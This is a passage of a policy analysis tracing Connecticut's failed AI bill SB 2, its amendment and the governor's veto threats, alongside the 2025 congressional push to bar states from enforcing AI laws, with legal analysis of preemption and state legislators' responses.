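# Connecticut's SB 2 and the 2025 federal push to preempt state AI laws

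## The Connecticut bill and the federal moratorium

Senate Bill 2 of 2025 (SB 2), "An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence", was a Connecticut bill to regulate how companies use AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Milford, wrote the bill. He had also led the effort to create a working group on AI policy for lawmakers from many states. The state Senate passed SB 2 on May 14, 2025. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened to veto it, and the bill died when the session ended on June 4 without a vote in the state House.

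In the same weeks, Congress was considering a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state laws when it acts within its powers, which is called preemption. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from that summer's budget bill.

### The 2024 bill

Maroney's first AI bill, in 2023, made the state government disclose its own use of AI, and Lamont signed it. Maroney met more resistance in 2024 with a bill, also numbered SB 2, to curb bias in the AI systems that companies use. The Senate passed it 24 to 12 on April 24, 2024, on party lines. Connecticut Public, in *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024), called the vote a surprise because a compromise offer had failed to satisfy the governor two days before.

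Lamont threatened to veto the 2024 bill, and the House let the session end on May 8 without acting on it. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024), Lamont, a former businessman, feared that the bill would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier among the states. He had both concerns a year before the moratorium appeared in Congress. Nine days after the session ended, Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state law of this kind.

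### What the 2025 bill required

Maroney tried again in January 2025. On April 9, his committee sent the Senate a version printed as the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It centered on "consequential decisions", meaning those with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a resident's access to employment, education, credit, housing, insurance, legal services, essential government services or health care. An AI system was high-risk if it was intended to make such a decision or to be a substantial factor in making it. The bill addressed algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as any use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on a characteristic, such as race or sex, that state or federal law protects.

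If an employer bought software that ranks job applicants, the bill would have treated the software company as the developer and the employer as the deployer. From October 1, 2026, both would have had to use "reasonable care" to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer would have had to give the employer a summary of the training data and describe the system's known limitations and its own tests for bias. It would also have had to publish a statement of how it managed discrimination risks.

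The employer would have had heavier duties. It would have had to run a risk management program, with the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal standards agency) as one standard for judging it, and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the software. A developer or deployer that found its system had discriminated against at least 1,000 people would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general. Firms that build someone else's system into their own product, which the bill called integrators, would also have had to use reasonable care.

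The employer would have had to tell applicants beforehand that it was using such a system. A rejected applicant could have learned the main reasons for the decision, corrected wrong data, and appealed a decision based on that data, with human review where technically feasible.

The attorney general would have enforced these requirements, but the bill included protections for businesses. In any enforcement case, a company that had carried out the listed duties would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption. Many deployers could have transferred most of their duties to the developer by contract.

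### The amendment of May 14

Little of that remained after the day of the Senate vote. Before the vote that day, Maroney announced that he had rewritten the two sections on algorithmic discrimination to reward precautions instead of requiring them, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. One draft in the Connecticut General Assembly's files, which Maroney filed but the Senate never adopted, shows how such a reward could work. It would have shielded a company from punitive damages in certain discrimination suits if the company had met recognized risk standards or taken steps much like those the April text required. The shield would not have covered wanton, willful or grossly negligent conduct.

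That was still too much to win the votes Maroney wanted. At about 9:30 in the evening, he reached a deal with Senate Republicans that removed both sections. *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the amended bill, lists what the amendment took out: the reasonable-care provisions; the separate duties of developers, integrators and deployers; and the rules on general-purpose models and synthetic content. The term "algorithmic discrimination" disappeared from the bill. In the text that the Connecticut General Assembly published, the list of consequential decisions no longer included health care or insurance. The next day, a press release from the bill's sponsors, the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), still named health care among the decisions covered,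 possibly because the drafting ran so late.

The amendment kept most of the consumer protections. Businesses would have had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless it would be obvious to a reasonable person. Deployers would still have had to notify consumers before a consequential decision and, after an adverse one, offer reasons, a chance to make corrections and a limited appeal. Only the attorney general could have enforced these duties, and consumers could not have sued under them. The bill would also have made it a crime to spread synthetic intimate images of a person, created an online AI academy, and required a plan for a regulatory "sandbox", a program that lets a company test a product under lighter rules. Employers giving notice of mass layoffs would have had to disclose whether AI or other technological change was a reason.

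The rejected job applicant would still have learned that software had helped to reject her, and roughly why. But SB 2 would no longer have required anyone to check in advance whether the software rejected Black applicants more often than white ones. She could have appealed only if the personal data was wrong, and a system can discriminate even when its data is accurate. She could still have sued under ordinary civil rights law.

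CT Mirror (2025), a Connecticut news site, reported that Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat who had worked on the issue with Maroney, voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it". The bill passed 32 to 4 shortly before midnight, with support from all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans. Republicans Tony Hwang, Eric Berthel, Ryan Fazio and Rob Sampson voted against it. The Connecticut General Assembly's official history of the bill lists the vote as Senate roll call 173.

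### Lamont's objections and his own bill

On the day of the vote, Lamont told reporters that he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut "probably stricter and broader than most". Critics usually use "patchwork" to mean many differing state AI laws that a company must obey at once. According to Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill*, he also said that the state's consumer protection laws were already strong, and that if Connecticut became known as a regulator, 30 other states would try to take its best programmers.

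His commissioner of economic development, Daniel O'Keefe, had made much the same argument at the bill's public hearing in February. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's committee report, he testified that the state should strengthen existing rules instead of writing new ones, that the antidiscrimination provisions were unnecessary and could have a "chilling effect", and that companies might leave the state rather than comply. Without federal action, O'Keefe wanted Connecticut to work with its neighbors on a regional approach.

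The argument from existing law has some support in the April text, which covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. SB 2 added a duty to look for it. Whether the state needed that duty depends on how often biased software goes unnoticed. On that point, the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which enforces the state's existing antidiscrimination laws, disagreed with O'Keefe. It testified in favor of SB 2, arguing that AI systems need consistent oversight because they learn from data shaped by past discrimination.

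The objection to a patchwork of state laws fits the April text better than the text the Senate passed. By midnight on May 14, most of the duties that would have forced companies to build Connecticut-specific compliance programs were gone, leaving businesses mainly with requirements to provide notices, explanations and appeals. A company operating in many states might still have disliked these requirements, but the amended bill is harder to see as stricter and broader than most, since Colorado had already enacted the fuller version.

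Governor Lamont had a rival bill, SB 1249, introduced at his request, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It was mainly an economic development measure. It called for a regulatory sandbox, a fund to invest in Connecticut companies working on AI or quantum technology, and a review of the state's most useful data (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). The two bills overlapped on the sandbox and on AI in state agencies, and they went through the General Law Committee together on March 21. The dispute was over the opening sections of SB 2, which put duties on private companies.

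### No vote in the House

The morning after the Senate vote, Lamont sounded more open. "Let me read it," he said, and he thanked Maroney for seeking broad support. But Matt Ritter, the Democratic speaker of the House, questioned whether Connecticut should be the first state to regulate in this way and said he tended to agree with the governor. "I think we're too small," Ritter said, adding that it would be easier once other states or Congress had acted. Colorado had passed a law a year earlier, but it was not yet in force.

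SB 2 went on the House calendar on May 16, and its official history records no later action. CT Mirror reported that House Speaker Ritter, who decides which bills reach the floor, declined to call it for a vote after Lamont threatened a veto, as had happened in 2024. The bill's 32 votes in the Senate were well above the two-thirds needed there to override a veto, but it could not become law without a House vote. It was still on the calendar when the session ended on June 4.

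Some of SB 2's less disputed parts became law through other legislation. The state budget included $500,000 for the AI academy and made spreading synthetic "revenge porn" a crime from October 1, 2025. A separate privacy act gave consumers new rights over automated decisions. In 2026 Maroney introduced a new bill, SB 5. It passed the Senate 32 to 4, the same vote as SB 2 (CT Mirror, 2026), and the House 131 to 17 (Connecticut General Assembly, *Vote for SB-5 Roll Call Number 176*, 2026).

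### The moratorium in Congress

The federal proposal moved much faster. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published it on May 11, 2025, as a short passage in their part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The committee approved its part 30 to 24 on May 14, hours before the Connecticut Senate voted on SB 2. The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted yes, said afterward that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

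The ban on state AI laws was in a budget bill for a procedural reason. Most legislation in the US Senate needs 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans had 53 seats. The budget reconciliation procedure lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority, so a provision in a reconciliation bill can become law without any votes from the other party.

Under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to a reconciliation provision that has no real effect on federal spending or revenue, or whose effect is merely incidental to the policy it makes. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions violate the rule.

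The House version, a flat prohibition, was an obvious candidate for removal under the Senate's Byrd rule, which restricts non-budgetary provisions in reconciliation bills. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore published a different version on June 5 that required states to observe the moratorium to receive federal broadband money. The parliamentarian allowed this approach in late June, after Cruz had changed it to apply the condition to $500 million in new funds.

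Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected to the moratorium because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that would have shortened it from ten years to five and spared some state laws, including ones on children's online safety and people's likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the new language would not protect the people it was meant to protect. Before dawn on July 1 the Senate adopted her amendment to strike the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

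The lopsided vote made opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to strike it, as did other Republicans who had been ready to pass it two days before. Once the compromise had failed, they had little to gain by voting for a provision that was going to lose. The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day, and Trump signed it on July 4.

### The two calendars side by side

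SB 2 had been before the legislature since January 8 when the moratorium became public on May 11, so the two were pending together for only the last 24 days of a session of nearly five months. In the Judiciary Committee, which approved SB 2 on May 6, Senator John Kissel, a Republican, had already cited the Trump administration's support for AI as a reason not to regulate. On May 14, Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff mentioned the proposed moratorium in arguing for the bill.

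When Connecticut's session ended, the moratorium had passed only the US House, and Cruz had not yet published the Senate version. SB 2 died 27 days before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the federal budget bill.

| Date | Hartford | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | The 2024 bill dies in the House after Lamont's first veto threat | |
| January 8, 2025 | SB 2 goes to the General Law Committee | |
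| March 21 | The committee approves SB 2 and SB 1249 | |
| May 11 | | House Republicans publish the moratorium |
| May 14 | The state Senate narrows SB 2 and passes it, 32 to 4 | The Energy and Commerce Committee approves the moratorium |
| May 16 | SB 2 goes on the state House calendar | |
| May 22 | | The US House passes the budget bill with the moratorium in it |
| June 4 | The session ends without a House vote, and SB 2 dies | |
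| June 5 | | Cruz publishes the Senate version |
| June 29–30 | | Cruz and Blackburn announce a compromise, and Blackburn withdraws |
| July 1 | | The US Senate strikes the moratorium, 99 to 1 |

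## What the moratorium would have meant for SB 2

The moratorium could have hurt SB 2 legally, by stopping Connecticut from enforcing it, or politically, by giving officials in Hartford a reason to let it die. The legal damage would have been severe, because the moratorium would have made nearly every duty the bill still placed on businesses unenforceable. There is much less evidence of political damage.

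### The House text

The version that the US House passed on May 22 would have barred states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The full text, which appears in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), defined automated decision systems very broadly, as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". A program that ranks job applicants easily fits this definition, even if it is too simple for most people to call AI.

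Connecticut could still have passed SB 2, since the ban applied only to enforcement, but that distinction might not have mattered much in practice. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that states were unlikely to adopt new AI laws they could not enforce.

The moratorium had two exceptions. The simpler one let states enforce any provision to the extent that breaking it carries a criminal penalty. According to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this exception was added shortly before the House vote. It was not yet in the text on the night Connecticut's senators passed SB 2.

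To qualify for the other exception, a law had to meet three conditions. Its primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI or simplifying procedures for it, such as permits. It could not impose a substantive requirement on AI systems, for example on their design, documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a general law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable technology.

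These conditions were joined by "and", so read literally, they required a law to meet all of them. A general law such as a civil rights statute treats a human recruiter and a ranking program alike, but it would fail the first condition because its main purpose is not to help companies deploy AI. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, read the conditions more loosely in *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* (2025). It listed them as if they were separate exemptions and expected states to keep their general antidiscrimination and consumer protection laws.

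MultiState's conclusion may have been right, but for a different reason. A general law arguably does not regulate AI at all and so needs no exception. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, notes that courts apply a presumption against preemption. If courts found the wording ambiguous, they might limit the ban to laws directly about AI.

### The Senate versions and the broadband money

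Unlike the House text, Cruz's version tied the ban to federal funding, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). Connecticut would therefore have had to choose between enforcing SB 2 and taking money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet service.

Whether a state could realistically choose its AI laws over the federal money depended on how much it stood to lose. Cruz first applied the condition to the whole program. His later revision, which renamed the ban a "temporary pause", was meant to apply it only to the $500 million in new money. Democrats argued that the wording still put the full $42 billion at risk, and the Senate parliamentarian asked Cruz's committee to clarify it. MultiState pointed out that a state might give up its share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but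 that giving up its share of $42 billion would be much harder.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that runs the program, had allotted Connecticut about $144 million in 2023, roughly a third of one percent of the total. If the new money had followed the same proportions, the state would have stood to lose less than $2 million. Legislative staff had estimated that carrying out SB 2 could cost $3 million or more in the first budget year, according to Government Technology. A state willing to pay for the bill might have accepted the smaller loss too, but losing $144 million would have been much harder to accept.

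The five-year compromise between Cruz and Blackburn kept the funding condition. It exempted general laws, such as those on unfair or deceptive practices, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Connecticut could have tried to claim this exemption, because the amended SB 2 made a violation of its notice rules an unfair trade practice. But those rules applied only to AI, so it is hard to call them general, and a court would still have had to decide how much burden was undue.

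SB 2's duties were to begin on October 1, 2026. A ten-year moratorium signed on July 4, 2025 would have suspended them for almost nine years, and a five-year moratorium for less than four.

### The amended bill under the House text

For the bill as the Connecticut Senate amended it, the House text gives roughly these results:

| Provision of SB 2 | Could Connecticut have enforced it or carried it out? |
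|---|---|
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI | No |
| Notice, explanation, correction and appeal for consequential decisions | No |
| Crime of sharing synthetic intimate images | Yes |
| Plan for a regulatory sandbox | Yes |
| AI Academy | Yes |
| Data privacy changes | Mostly, but not as applied to profiling |
| Disclosure of AI-related layoffs | Unclear |
| Rules for state agencies' own use of AI | Unclear |

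Under the moratorium, a rejected job applicant would have lost the advance notice, reasons for the decision and limited appeal that the amended bill still offered. The text published by the Connecticut General Assembly required the reasons to include how far the software had contributed to the decision, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from.

These duties apply only when software contributes to a decision. They restrict automated decision systems rather than removing obstacles to their use, so they fail the first condition of the broad exception. The criminal exception does not apply either, because an unfair trade practice under SB 2 is not a crime.

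The moratorium would have barred the attorney general, SB 2's only enforcer, from enforcing these duties, so an employer could have ignored them all without consequence. The applicant would have kept any claim under federal civil rights law, which the moratorium did not affect, and probably any claim under Connecticut's. But she would have been less likely to learn that software had contributed to her rejection, and without knowing that, she might never have thought to bring a claim.

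The moratorium's phrase "or otherwise regulating" left little room for Connecticut to argue that a duty to inform people regulates the employer rather than the software. Cantwell listed Utah's AI disclosure law among those the ban would block, and MultiState thought it would "almost certainly" prohibit both chatbot notices and rules giving people human review of adverse decisions. The May 14 cuts therefore did not protect SB 2, because the ban would have stopped Connecticut from enforcing both the April version's duty of reasonable care and the milder notice requirements that remained.

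The late exception would have preserved SB 2's crime of sharing synthetic intimate images. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), the maximum penalty ranged from 30 days to five years in prison, with five years for someone who intended to harm the victim and spread the image online to several people. Cantwell read the exception as saving criminal laws on AI-generated sexual images but not laws that let victims sue. That limit would not have affected SB 2, which relied on prosecution.

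The moratorium was unlikely to block the sandbox or the AI Academy. SB 2 required only a plan for the sandbox, with recommendations due by January 1, 2026, and a sandbox closely fits the moratorium's exception for laws that remove legal obstacles to AI. The academy would not have regulated anyone.

SB 2's privacy changes would have altered which organizations had to obey the Connecticut Data Privacy Act. For example, they would have ended the exemption for nonprofits, while exempting insurers and many banks. Most of the act applies to personal data however a company processes it, and Connecticut could probably have kept enforcing those parts, including against newly covered organizations. But the act also lets consumers opt out of profiling (automated evaluation of a person) and requires companies to assess the risks of profiling. Cantwell said the ban would block both kinds of rules in 17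 states, including Connecticut. Connecticut's rules were already law, so the ban would have blocked them whether or not SB 2 passed.

Even the general parts of a privacy law might not have survived the moratorium. In The Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025), Amba Kak, codirector of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organization, said one of the exceptions could reasonably be read as protecting a privacy law like California's. But she warned against counting on courts to agree when the moratorium was otherwise so sweeping.

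The two analyses conflict on whether the moratorium would have reached the government's own use of AI. Connecticut law already requires state agencies to assess whether an AI system would discriminate unlawfully before adopting it, and SB 2 kept that rule. Cantwell thought the moratorium would reach rules on how states buy and use commercial AI, while MultiState expected such rules to stand. The House text had no exception for a state's own purchases, though it would be odd for Congress to stop a state from setting terms for them. It is also unclear whether the moratorium would have reached the layoff disclosure. Requiring employers to report a fact about AI is different from regulating AI, and the disclosure also covered other technological change.

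MultiState analyzed SB 2 itself in the week of the House vote and reached much the same conclusions on the main points. Its analysis, *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025), says the ban appears to block even the pared-back disclosure duties, while many of the provisions promoting AI would likely survive. It does not address the harder cases, especially privacy and state agencies.

The parts of SB 2 most likely to survive the moratorium were roughly the ones Lamont already liked. Craven (2025), in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*, reported that the governor supported the new criminal offense, AI research and job training, and Lamont's own bill included a sandbox. If Lamont expected the moratorium to pass, he might have had less reason to veto SB 2, because Congress would have suspended the sections he disliked.

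### Whether the moratorium helped to kill the bill

The timing is one reason to think the ban had a political effect. On May 14 a US House committee approved it, and within hours Maroney gave up the sections on algorithmic discrimination. Some Connecticut Republicans were also saying that Congress should regulate AI. Craven quoted Vincent Candelora, the party's leader in the state House, who said that laws in California and Colorado were not getting off the ground because "one state can't regulate this arena". The prospect of a federal ban could have made that argument more persuasive.

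In the state Senate, though, most of the Republican objections on record that night were about the burden of regulation rather than the moratorium. Tony Hwang asked why Connecticut was "in such a race to be first" and feared for small employers. The Connecticut Senate Republicans' *Senator Tony Hwang Votes Against SB 2* (2025) attributed his vote to concerns about over-regulation and stressed that he agreed with the governor. Stephen Harding, the Senate minority leader, said that earlier versions would have hindered businesses and hospitals. Bob Duff, a supporter of SB 2, brought up the moratorium before the debate as a sign that Connecticut could not expect Congress to regulate AI.

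Republican support for Maroney's legislation grew from no senators in 2024 to seven of the 11 in 2025, three days after the moratorium became public. The late cuts to the bill probably explain most of the increase. Pluribus News reported that Maroney had reworked the bill to win Republican votes and, ultimately, the support of the House and Lamont. Those aims are enough to explain the cuts without any pressure from Congress.

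The bill died in the state House, where opposition predated the moratorium. Lamont had threatened a veto in 2024, when, according to Fortune (2024), he wanted the governors to act together if Washington would not lead. His administration opposed SB 2 at the hearing on February 26, 2025, more than ten weeks before U.S. House Republicans published the moratorium, and Speaker Ritter was already disinclined to call a vote.

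CT Mirror reported that by the time of that hearing, the previous year's argument for leaving AI to Congress had "all but disappeared", because few people expected federal regulation under Trump. Senate President Martin Looney said this left the matter to the states. O'Keefe, Lamont's economic development commissioner, did not dispute Looney's view of Washington but still opposed the bill. He thought it was too early, and that a state with 1 percent of the US population should not go first in its region. So the Lamont administration's opposition did not depend on expecting Congress to act.

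Ritter tied the bill's chances to the governor. On the day of the Senate vote, he told Craven that if Maroney could reach a deal with the administration, "We'd love to run the bill." His remark the next day about waiting for other states or Congress referred to Congress making rules, but the moratorium would have made none for private companies.

On June 24, three weeks after the session, the *Hartford Business Journal* held a forum on the bill before more than 100 people. Ritter, a Democrat, and Harding, a Republican, both said that Connecticut should not be the first state to pass such a law (Krechevsky, 2025, *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation*). Ritter recalled asking Maroney, "Are we going to regulate the moon next?" Harding said that regulation was better left to the federal government, though he thought both parties could support smaller steps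 such as making deepfake revenge porn a crime. Both doubted that a comprehensive bill could pass in the future. Lamont and O'Keefe repeated their concerns about acting early.

The US Senate struck the moratorium a week after the forum, so it is unclear what these men would have said there with no ban pending. Still, they gave the same reasons they had given before May, and none of the remarks Krechevsky reported were about the ban.

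Lamont appears to have taken no public position on the moratorium itself. The closest is in a June 30 public radio report, WSHU's *CT leadership opposes federal AI regulation* (2025), where he called it "insane" for fifty states to do their own thing and wanted "the feds" to step up with guardrails for children. That does not settle whether he supported the moratorium, because it would have stopped the states without supplying the guardrails. In January 2026 he said that states should be free to act, according to the Hartford Business Journal's *Lamont proposes bill to protect kids from AI 'chatbots'* (2026). But by then the issue was Trump's December executive order to limit state AI laws, so the remark is poor evidence of what Lamont thought the previous June.

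Lamont's conduct in 2026 does bear on the question of cause, because federal hostility to state AI laws evidently did not stop him from signing one. With that executive order in place, he proposed safety rules for companion chatbots, and in June he signed Public Act 26-15, a law on online safety and AI. According to the State of Connecticut's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), he wrote the law with Maroney and Attorney General William Tong, partly in response to federal inaction. The comparison with the moratorium is imperfect, since an executive order is a weaker threat than an act of Congress.

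The moratorium may still have made caution in Hartford feel more normal. MultiState saw the May 14 cuts as part of a national shift in momentum against regulating AI, and the moratorium was a large part of that shift. But there is no sign that the moratorium changed the position of Lamont or Ritter, either of whom could stop the bill. On July 1, Maroney's office attributed the bill's failure in the House to Lamont's veto threat and did not blame Congress (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws*, 2025).

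## How Maroney and other state legislators responded

On May 14, 2025, the day the Connecticut Senate voted on SB 2, Maroney, seven other state legislators, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, published a joint letter against the moratorium. Over the next 13 months, Maroney signed three more letters against federal preemption. Republicans from the Connecticut Senate also signed the last one.

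### The joint letter

The eight legislators were all Democrats, from Connecticut, Colorado, Maryland, Minnesota, New York, Vermont and Virginia. They had probably hoped Republicans would join them. According to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*, Maryland senator Katie Fry Hester had described the day before an open letter that members of the multistate working group were preparing. She was approaching Republicans who had signed an earlier letter from the group, including Giovanni Capriglione of Texas. If she meant the May 14 letter, none of those Republicans signed it.

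The signers mainly objected that Congress would block state AI laws and put nothing in their place. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues wrote that the ban would apply even where AI caused measurable harm, for example through discriminatory lending or invasive workplace surveillance. They warned that it would block Colorado's law on AI in important decisions and the election deepfake laws that twenty states had passed.

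They made the same point against Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who had argued in the online journal Lawfare for preempting a growing patchwork of state laws. The legislators called this a "false choice" because Congress had no coherent federal law to offer. They said the actual alternative to the patchwork was "essentially zero enduring federal AI law", since executive orders come and go. They had no objection to a strong federal law but thought Congress was unlikely to pass one.

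This is a good argument against the moratorium as Republicans had drafted it, but it does not show that a patchwork is harmless. If many different state laws are expensive to obey, that is true whether or not Congress has a replacement ready, and a supporter could defend the ban as a way to give Congress time to act. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the US House, defended it as a stopgap and worried that the states would "get too far ahead" before Congress acted. But ten years is long for a stopgap, and the text did not require Congress to legislate during that time.

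The letter's signers were less careful about costs. They complained that Frazier and Thierer had not estimated the cost of regulation, but they offered no estimate of their own and called the expense trivial for trillion-dollar companies. But in Hartford, Senator Hwang had worried about small employers, which SB 2 would have covered as deployers whenever they used AI to choose among job applicants. The signers also exaggerated when they wrote that the ban would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy legislation, since most privacy rules apply whether or not a company uses AI.

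Hester and Marcus (2025) published a shorter version, *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees*, in Lawfare on May 19. They dropped the reply to Frazier and Thierer, including the passage on the false choice, but kept the claim that the moratorium was probably unconstitutional.

### The Tenth Amendment and interstate commerce

That claim rested on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. The legislators thought it "pretty clear" that the moratorium went too far. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the House text covered only AI in interstate commerce. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota was already using that argument to defend the ban. Farlow, writing for Vanderbilt's law school after the moratorium failed, also thought the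 commerce power was clearly sufficient. The legislators had expected this objection, but their only answer was to predict years of lawsuits.

Opponents had a better argument in the anticommandeering doctrine, which the Supreme Court derives from the same amendment. Congress may regulate people and companies, and its rules override conflicting state law, but it may not give orders to state governments. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports gambling. That ban neither restricted private gamblers and bookmakers nor gave them rights, so the Court could read it only as an order to the states.

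The moratorium looks similar at first sight, since it told states what they could not enforce and set no rules for AI companies. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* makes this argument and calls the question "not a close case". But the Airline Deregulation Act also tells states what laws they may not enforce, and the Court approved of it in *Murphy*, reading it as giving airlines a federal right to set their fares and routes. Just Security replies that the airline law was part of a comprehensive federal scheme for the industry, and that AI had no such scheme.

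In *Moratoria After Murphy*, written while he was a law student at Yale, Riggs argues that Congress needs no such scheme. No Supreme Court decision has struck down an explicit preemption clause for lack of one. Courts already strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject, as the Supreme Court did in 1959 with an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps. If judges can do that under the Commerce Clause alone, Congress should be able to do it by statute. On this reading, the moratorium would have given companies a federal right not to be subject to state AI laws. Riggs nevertheless thinks broad preemption without a federal standard is a bad idea.

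Riggs's argument is hardest to make for a moratorium that blocks only new laws. Californians might then live under an AI rule that Montana could no longer adopt, and it is hard to see what right the two states' residents would share. The House text avoided this problem because it suspended existing laws too. The moratorium on internet taxes that President Clinton signed in 1998, which Cruz had named as a model, was also a precedent of sorts. It barred states from levying certain taxes and created no federal tax to replace them, though it came twenty years before *Murphy*.

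Riggs's argument seems stronger, mainly because the airline law shows that a ban addressed to the states can still be valid. But the Court wrote in *Murphy* that every form of preemption rests on a law regulating private actors, so a challenge would not have been frivolous. The legislators' argument became weaker once Cruz turned the ban into a condition on broadband money. Just Security acknowledges that Congress may attach conditions to its grants if they are not coercive, so the dispute would then have been about how much money a state stood to lose.

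### The letter from 260 legislators

Republicans did join the next effort, a June 3 letter in which 260 state legislators from all 50 states, including Maroney, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie's announcement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House, and Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in South Dakota's Senate, led the letter.

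The passages StateScoop quoted make practical arguments that Republicans could accept without wanting a law like SB 2. The legislators wrote that they regularly heard from constituents about online harms, and that state and local governments were "more nimble" than Congress and federal agencies. They listed laws states had already passed to make AI use more transparent to consumers, set terms for government purchases, and protect patients and artists. They argued that a ban would freeze policy "at a time when experimentation is vital".

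Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said there was room to debate preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time.

Capriglione was the most useful Republican ally because he wrote Texas's AI law and came from Cruz's state and party. He told Senator John Cornyn of Texas and Cruz's staff that he opposed the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*. The lobbying evidently did not persuade Cruz, who kept pushing the proposal until the last night.

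The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents legislators and staff from both parties, wrote to every US senator in late June. Its president was Wayne Harper, a Republican leader in Utah's Senate. NCSL (2025) objected to the ten-year ban and to tying broadband money to it, and asked Congress to work with the states "without coercion or federal overreach".

The letters' influence in Washington is hard to judge. Blackburn's withdrawal broke the deal in the Senate, and her stated concerns were children, creators and conservatives. The letters did have an effect among the state legislators themselves. Monique Priestley of Vermont, who signed both the joint letter and Maroney's later one in 2026, told Privacy Daily that the moratorium had brought state legislators from both parties closer together on technology policy. Members of the working group planned to meet the day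 after the Senate vote.

### Maroney's statements in June and July

On June 4, the last day of Connecticut's session, Maroney was already talking about SB 2 as a lost bill. In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Even MTG Agrees* (2025), he called Marjorie Taylor Greene's late objection to the moratorium "a wake-up call to every lawmaker" and regretted that Connecticut had missed "a real opportunity this session to lead on this issue". Lamont and Ritter had not wanted the state to lead on it. The release still described SB 2 as one of the most comprehensive bills in the country, although Maroney had removed its sections on discrimination three weeks earlier.

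His next statement, dated June 26, was more specific. In the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump’s Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025), he said states would no longer be able to set rules for self-driving cars, keep children safe online, enforce their existing data privacy laws, or act against deepfake revenge porn.

Under Cruz's version, which was then pending, Connecticut could in principle have kept all these powers by refusing the broadband money. But the Center for American Progress (2025) and Senate Democrats thought the whole broadband program was probably still at stake, so the state might not have had a free choice.

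For a state that accepted the money, Maroney's list was partly right:

- **Self-driving cars.** He was probably right, because rules written specifically for these cars regulate an AI system. Ordinary traffic laws are a different matter.
- **Children online.** The ban would probably have reached rules for chatbots and recommendation algorithms, though not every child safety law. Three days later Cruz and Blackburn offered an exemption for such laws, which suggests that the earlier text did not clearly protect them.
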